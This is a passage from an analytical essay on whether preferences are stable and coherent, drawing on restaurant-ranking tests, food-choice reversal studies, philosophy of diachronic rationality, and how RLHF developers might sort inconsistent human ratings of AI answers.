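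Bettman, Luce and Payne replied in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) that constructed preferences can be stable and that existing research already dealt with stability. They found the idea of an "inherent" preference unclear and thought it better to study the conditions under which preferences become stable. They added that context can change how much people enjoy something, as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. If the music in a restaurant makes the food more enjoyable, there may be no liking for the food that is independent of context.

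Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, took a position between the two. They suggest that people have lasting dispositions towards general qualities such as comfort or speed, and work out on the spot what these imply for a particular product. A child who has never eaten chocolate may already like sweet things, and so prefer chocolate to broccoli on first tasting both. They cite a 1993 model by Tversky and Simonson that combines the two parts:

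V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S)

Here v(x) is how much you like restaurant x in any setting, g(x, S) is the effect of setting S, and θ is how much the setting counts. Suppose v is 7 for a trattoria and 6 for a noodle shop, θ is 0.5, and g is 0 except in cold weather, when it is 3 for the noodle shop. On a mild day you rank the trattoria higher, by 7 to 6. On a cold day you rank the noodle shop higher, by 7.5 to 7, although your underlying liking for each place is the same. If you make both lists on cold days, they match, even though the setting decided the order.

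Kivetz and colleagues also point out that some of the best-known evidence that preferences are constructed depends on people already having preferences. Suppose people are choosing between a central hotel and a cheaper one further out. Adding a third hotel that costs as much as the central one but has a slightly less convenient location makes them more likely to choose the central one. This works only if they already prefer a better location at the same price. According to *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, the extra option also changes how much weight people give to each attribute, and the change persists in a later choice. That supports Bettman, Luce and Payne's point that a constructed preference can be stable.

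Simonson's idea is hard to test because a disposition that can change while dormant fits almost any result. Kivetz and colleagues admit this, using the example of a pillow that Simonson liked immediately. They ask whether the pillow activated a dormant preference or something in the shop influenced him without his noticing. Researchers could use people's other tastes to predict how much they will like an unfamiliar food, then serve it in different settings and compare how much of the variation in liking the predictions and the settings explain.

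Mismatched lists may therefore show that people don't have a complete ordering ready to report, but something stable could still shape what they list.

### A restaurant test that separates the explanations

A better test would need five changes to the original:

- Each person first names every restaurant they have eaten at more than once, with reminders, and the researcher prints twenty of the names on a sheet. They rank these, so they can't leave one out by forgetting it.
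- The instruction names a purpose, such as a weekday dinner with a friend at your own expense. This stops "favourite" from meaning different things on different days.
- They rank the restaurants in the morning and again that evening. Tastes rarely change in a day, so most of the differences should be noise.
- They do it again in weeks 5 and 9, which makes it possible to separate noise from lasting change.
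- The researcher compares restaurants that are far apart in rank as well as neighbours.

The last change is useful because noise rarely reverses the order of restaurants that are far apart in value. Suppose each restaurant is better than the next by 0.3 standard deviations of the noise. Two neighbours will change order between two rankings 49% of the time, but two restaurants ten places apart will do so only 3% of the time. If many distant pairs change order, noise of this kind is a poor explanation. To avoid picking pairs that were far apart only by luck, the researcher should choose them from the first ranking and look for reversals among the later rankings.

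None of this would show whether people store an ordering or build it the same way each time. To find out, researchers should show half the people the names in a new printed order on some occasions.

| Explanation | Reversals after four weeks compared with the same day | Reversals after eight weeks compared with four | Effect of a new printed order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed tastes and noise | About the same | About the same | None |
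| Tastes that drift, and noise | More | More | None |
| Preferences built when asked | Depends on what people remember and notice | Depends on what people remember and notice | Moves some restaurants in a predictable direction |

Twenty places are hard to remember exactly, but most people will still remember their top few in the evening. Remembering those would make noise look smaller than it is.

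A small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that stronger preferences are more stable. Participants compared two chatbot answers to their own questions, one of which drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 74% of cases where they had called it much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the difference could easily be chance. People could also answer "about the same", and doing so the second time presumably counted as inconsistent, so they probably switched sides less often than these figures imply.

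### Are values like restaurant preferences?

The strongest argument for the comparison is that people also change their minds about values when a decision is close, as they did with the contested kidney patients. But the order of people's values seems to last for many years even though their answers are noisy, and this is the strongest argument against it.

Food also differs from values because people like variety in what they eat. Someone who wants noodles after a week of pasta isn't being inconsistent, but few people would want variety in which patients they save. Changes in a list of restaurants could therefore make people's values look less settled than they are.

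On the other hand, diners learn something from every meal, while people rarely face the conflicts between values that Hollen thought they needed to settle how they rank those values. In that respect, values could be less settled than tastes in food. The comparison probably works best for the middle of a ranking, where the positions of both restaurants and values change most.

### Changing over time and contradicting yourself

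Even if values are like restaurants, the conclusion that they are "neither stable nor coherent" makes two claims, and mismatched lists are relevant only to stability. Suppose someone's true ranking of three restaurants changes every month:

| Month | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | A | B | C |
| April | B | C | A |
| May | C | A | B |

These preferences are very unstable, but they are coherent within each month. If a researcher asks the person to choose between A and B in March, B and C in April, and C and A in May, the person will choose A, then B, then C. Together, the answers seem to form a cycle, although the person never had cyclic preferences.

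Evidence of incoherence has to come from questions asked close together. Lusk (2019), in *Income and (Ir) rational food choice*, looked for contradictions within a single survey, using almost 540,000 food choices by nearly 60,000 people. According to Faunalytics' *Food, Income, And The Desire For Variety*, each person went through nine imaginary shopping trips, choosing from the same eight foods or buying nothing, and only the prices changed between trips.

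Lusk counted a reversal when someone chose food A over food B even though A cost more, and at another point chose B over A even though B cost more. For example, if you pay $8 for steak when chicken is $5, you seem to like steak better. If you then pay $7 for chicken when steak is $6, you seem to like chicken better. The price changes can't explain the switch, because steak got cheaper and chicken got more expensive. Unlike Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals, these involve only choices.

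Forty-seven percent of people made at least one reversal, and those people averaged 2.84 reversals each. All eight foods were on the screen, so nobody could forget one, and hardly anyone's lasting tastes change in the middle of a survey. Lusk thinks such reversals are hard to reconcile with any model of rational choice.

That may be too strong. Noise could produce many of them, because each person made nine choices and could slip on any one. If 7% of choices were slips and every slip caused a reversal, 48% of people would have at least one reversal. Some slips wouldn't cause a reversal, so reaching 48% would take a slip rate above 7%, though not necessarily a very high one.

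Some people may also have treated the questions as nine real shopping trips and bought different things for variety. As the number of reversals rose, people gave more importance to novelty and much less to price. Someone who wants steak unless they have just bought it has a coherent preference about a week of dinners rather than a single meal.

Reversals were more common among people who had higher incomes or spent more on food. Of households that spent under $20 a week on food at home, 37% had a reversal, compared with 53% of those that spent $160 or more. Both links remained after the researchers allowed for a taste for novelty. A mistake costs richer people relatively less, so they may take less care. But part of the difference comes from the method, because someone who always buys the cheapest food can never have a reversal, however confused their preferences are. Lusk shows that the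 method is better at detecting instability in people with higher incomes.

The survey is therefore good evidence that many people's choices don't fit a single fixed ranking of eight foods. It is weaker evidence that their preferences are incoherent, because it can't distinguish contradictory preferences from mistakes or a taste for variety. Asking some of the questions twice at the same prices would help measure how often people make mistakes.

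### Does rationality require the same ranking next month?

Philosophers disagree about whether changing your ranking between occasions is irrational. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* distinguishes synchronic requirements, which apply at one time, from diachronic ones, which apply across time. The ban on preference cycles is usually synchronic, whereas a rule against ranking A above B in March and B above A in April would be diachronic.

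Hedden's *Time-slice rationality* argues that, for judging rationality, your relationship to yourself at another time isn't importantly different from your relationship to another person. If two friends can disagree about the trattoria without either being irrational, your March and April selves can too. Hedden supports this partly with puzzle cases in which it is unclear whether an earlier and a later person are the same person. It would be odd if we had to settle that before judging whether the later one was rational.

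The view seems right for restaurants but less so for values. Someone who puts equality first on Mondays and last on Tuesdays, for no reason, seems to be making a mistake. Hedden's chapter *Replacing Diachronic Principles* (2015) addresses this kind of worry. If only one set of preferences is rational in a given situation, anyone who changes theirs while the situation stays the same must be irrational either before or after the change, so no rule about change is needed. If several sets are rational, only a rule about change could forbid wild swings between them. Hedden tentatively defends the claim that only one set is rational. That is hard to accept for food, since two people with the same information can surely rationally prefer different restaurants.

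A more practical argument for stability is that people have to carry out plans. *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* points out that people pursue goals in steps, have limited time to deliberate, and may change what they want along the way. Someone who reconsiders their career every week may never finish their training. The need to finish plans gives people a good reason to stick to some decisions even when their preferences waver, but hardly any reason to keep the same sixth-favourite restaurant from one month to the next.

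### Sorting people's ratings of AI answers

AI developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) face the practical problem of how to treat unstable answers. In this method, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should first check whether the ratings express preferences at all. They sort ratings into genuine preferences, constructed preferences, non-attitudes (Converse's term for answers with no opinion behind them) and measurement artefacts, which come from problems with the task, such as a rater misunderstanding it.

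They suggest training on genuine preferences, treating constructed ones with caution, and excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight. To tell the three apart, they propose four measures of consistency. Temporal consistency, for instance, is the share of repeated items that a person answers the same way. They suggest counting scores within about 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale as the same.

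| Measure | What changes between the two questions | What a low score suggests | Use in their experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal | The time | A non-attitude | 44 cases of conflicting ratings |
| Framing | The wording, but not the meaning | A constructed preference | Three pairs of equivalent requests |
| Order | Which answer comes first | Carelessness | None |
| Cross-item | The item, but not the value involved | No clear position, or an unsettled one | Only a related measure |

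Scores on these measures don't always have the meaning given in the table. A person who thinks two answers are equally good will pick each about half the time, and so get the same low temporal score as someone with no opinion. A high score can also mislead, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent but may not be rating what the researchers intended.

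The temporal data come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences.

These percentages don't show that the measures can tell the types apart. All 44 cases failed the same test of temporal consistency, and the researchers sorted them largely by content. They put conflicting ratings of greetings under non-attitudes because they couldn't think of any real preference about a greeting. Unsurprisingly, every case involving generic content ended up there. The figures also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at conflicting ratings.

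One test of framing used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request to an AI would be. For three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points within a pair. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

But nobody in this dataset rated an identical request twice, so ordinary noise could account for some of these differences. For one pair of requests, about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, yet the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3. If the wording had shifted ratings in one direction, the averages should have differed more. The reactor requests, with averages of 79.6 and 64.7, are better evidence that wording affects ratings, although some people may have thought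 that "ignoring alarms" sounded worse than maximising power.

The paper applies two of its four measures to data, and the results illustrate the categories more than they test them. A proper test would repeat identical questions to measure noise, change the wording or order for a random half of the raters, and check whether people classified as having genuine preferences give the same answers months later.

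### Acting on someone else's changing answers

Suppose a relative has to make a medical decision for you, and your past answers about what matters most to you conflict. The relative could average them, which removes a lot of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat that as a weak preference for A. But averaging preserves any influence that was the same each time, such as the order of the options. It also works badly when your preferences have really changed. If you became a vegetarian in April, an average of your March and May lists of favourite restaurants might put the steakhouse in the middle, which matches neither your old preferences nor your new ones.

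Averaging can even create incoherence. In the table of monthly rankings, A ranks above B in two of the three months, B ranks above C in two, and C ranks above A in two. Combining the months by majority therefore produces a cycle, even though the person's preferences were coherent every month.

Another option is to act only on the answers that stay the same. For the seven restaurants on both lettered lists, this would put A and B first, then C and D, then E, then F and G, and leave the order within each pair open. That seems fair, but it gives no guidance on close calls, which are often where a relative needs help. It can also discard many answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only clear preferences because slight ones were less repeatable, which left 291 of the 821 judgements that had passed its quality checks.

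Keeping only the most consistent people is riskier, because they may have different values from everyone else. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Some close verdicts would change whichever raters were dropped, so dropping a random half would be a useful comparison.

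Their measure of consistency also has a problem. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. Someone who condemns every request within a theme will therefore look more consistent than someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones. A developer who kept only the "consistent" raters might be selecting strict ones.

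The relative could also look to your preferences about your own preferences (meta-preferences). You might want to be more generous than you are, or be happy for your favourite film to depend on your mood. In *Preference synthesis illustrated*, the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong (2020) gives the example of ranking ten Star Wars films. He says the order didn't exist in his head until he worked it out, and that he would have produced a substantially different one in another mood. He was clear only about the best, *The Empire Strikes Back*, and the worst, *The Phantom Menace*.

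Armstrong began with a few easy comparisons, then compared other films on whatever seemed relevant, such as their characters or originality. When his preferences formed a circle, he adjusted them until they fitted a single order. He identified three meta-preferences that might have guided him: avoiding circular preferences, favouring criteria he could defend in public, and wanting to show that *Revenge of the Sith* wasn't a bad film. He really liked *The Rise of Skywalker*, but didn't feel he could justify putting it above *A New Hope*.

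He expects an AI could do the same job more systematically and get a more stable result. But he doubts that all three were meta-preferences, since the wish to defend *Revenge of the Sith* looks more like an ordinary preference. A commenter on his post questioned whether people have systematic meta-preferences or only statistical regularities in what they prefer. If people construct their meta-preferences too, these will vary with mood and context like the preferences they are supposed to settle. One person's account of ranking films describes how someone can build a ranking around a few fixed points, but it can't show how common this is.

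Finally, the relative could show you your conflicting answers and let you decide which to keep. This respects your right to change your mind, and you may know that one answer was a slip. But thinking it over can create a preference. People defended faces they hadn't chosen, and came to see the features of a chosen job as better than they had before. You may likewise find reasons for whichever answers you start from, March's or April's.

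Researchers could check this by showing half of a group their March list first and the other half their April list first, then asking everyone for a final ranking. If people mostly kept whichever list they saw first, their reflection would have settled on a ranking without discovering what they preferred all along. Reflection also can't help when the person is unable to take part, such as when they are unconscious, which is often why a relative has to decide for them.
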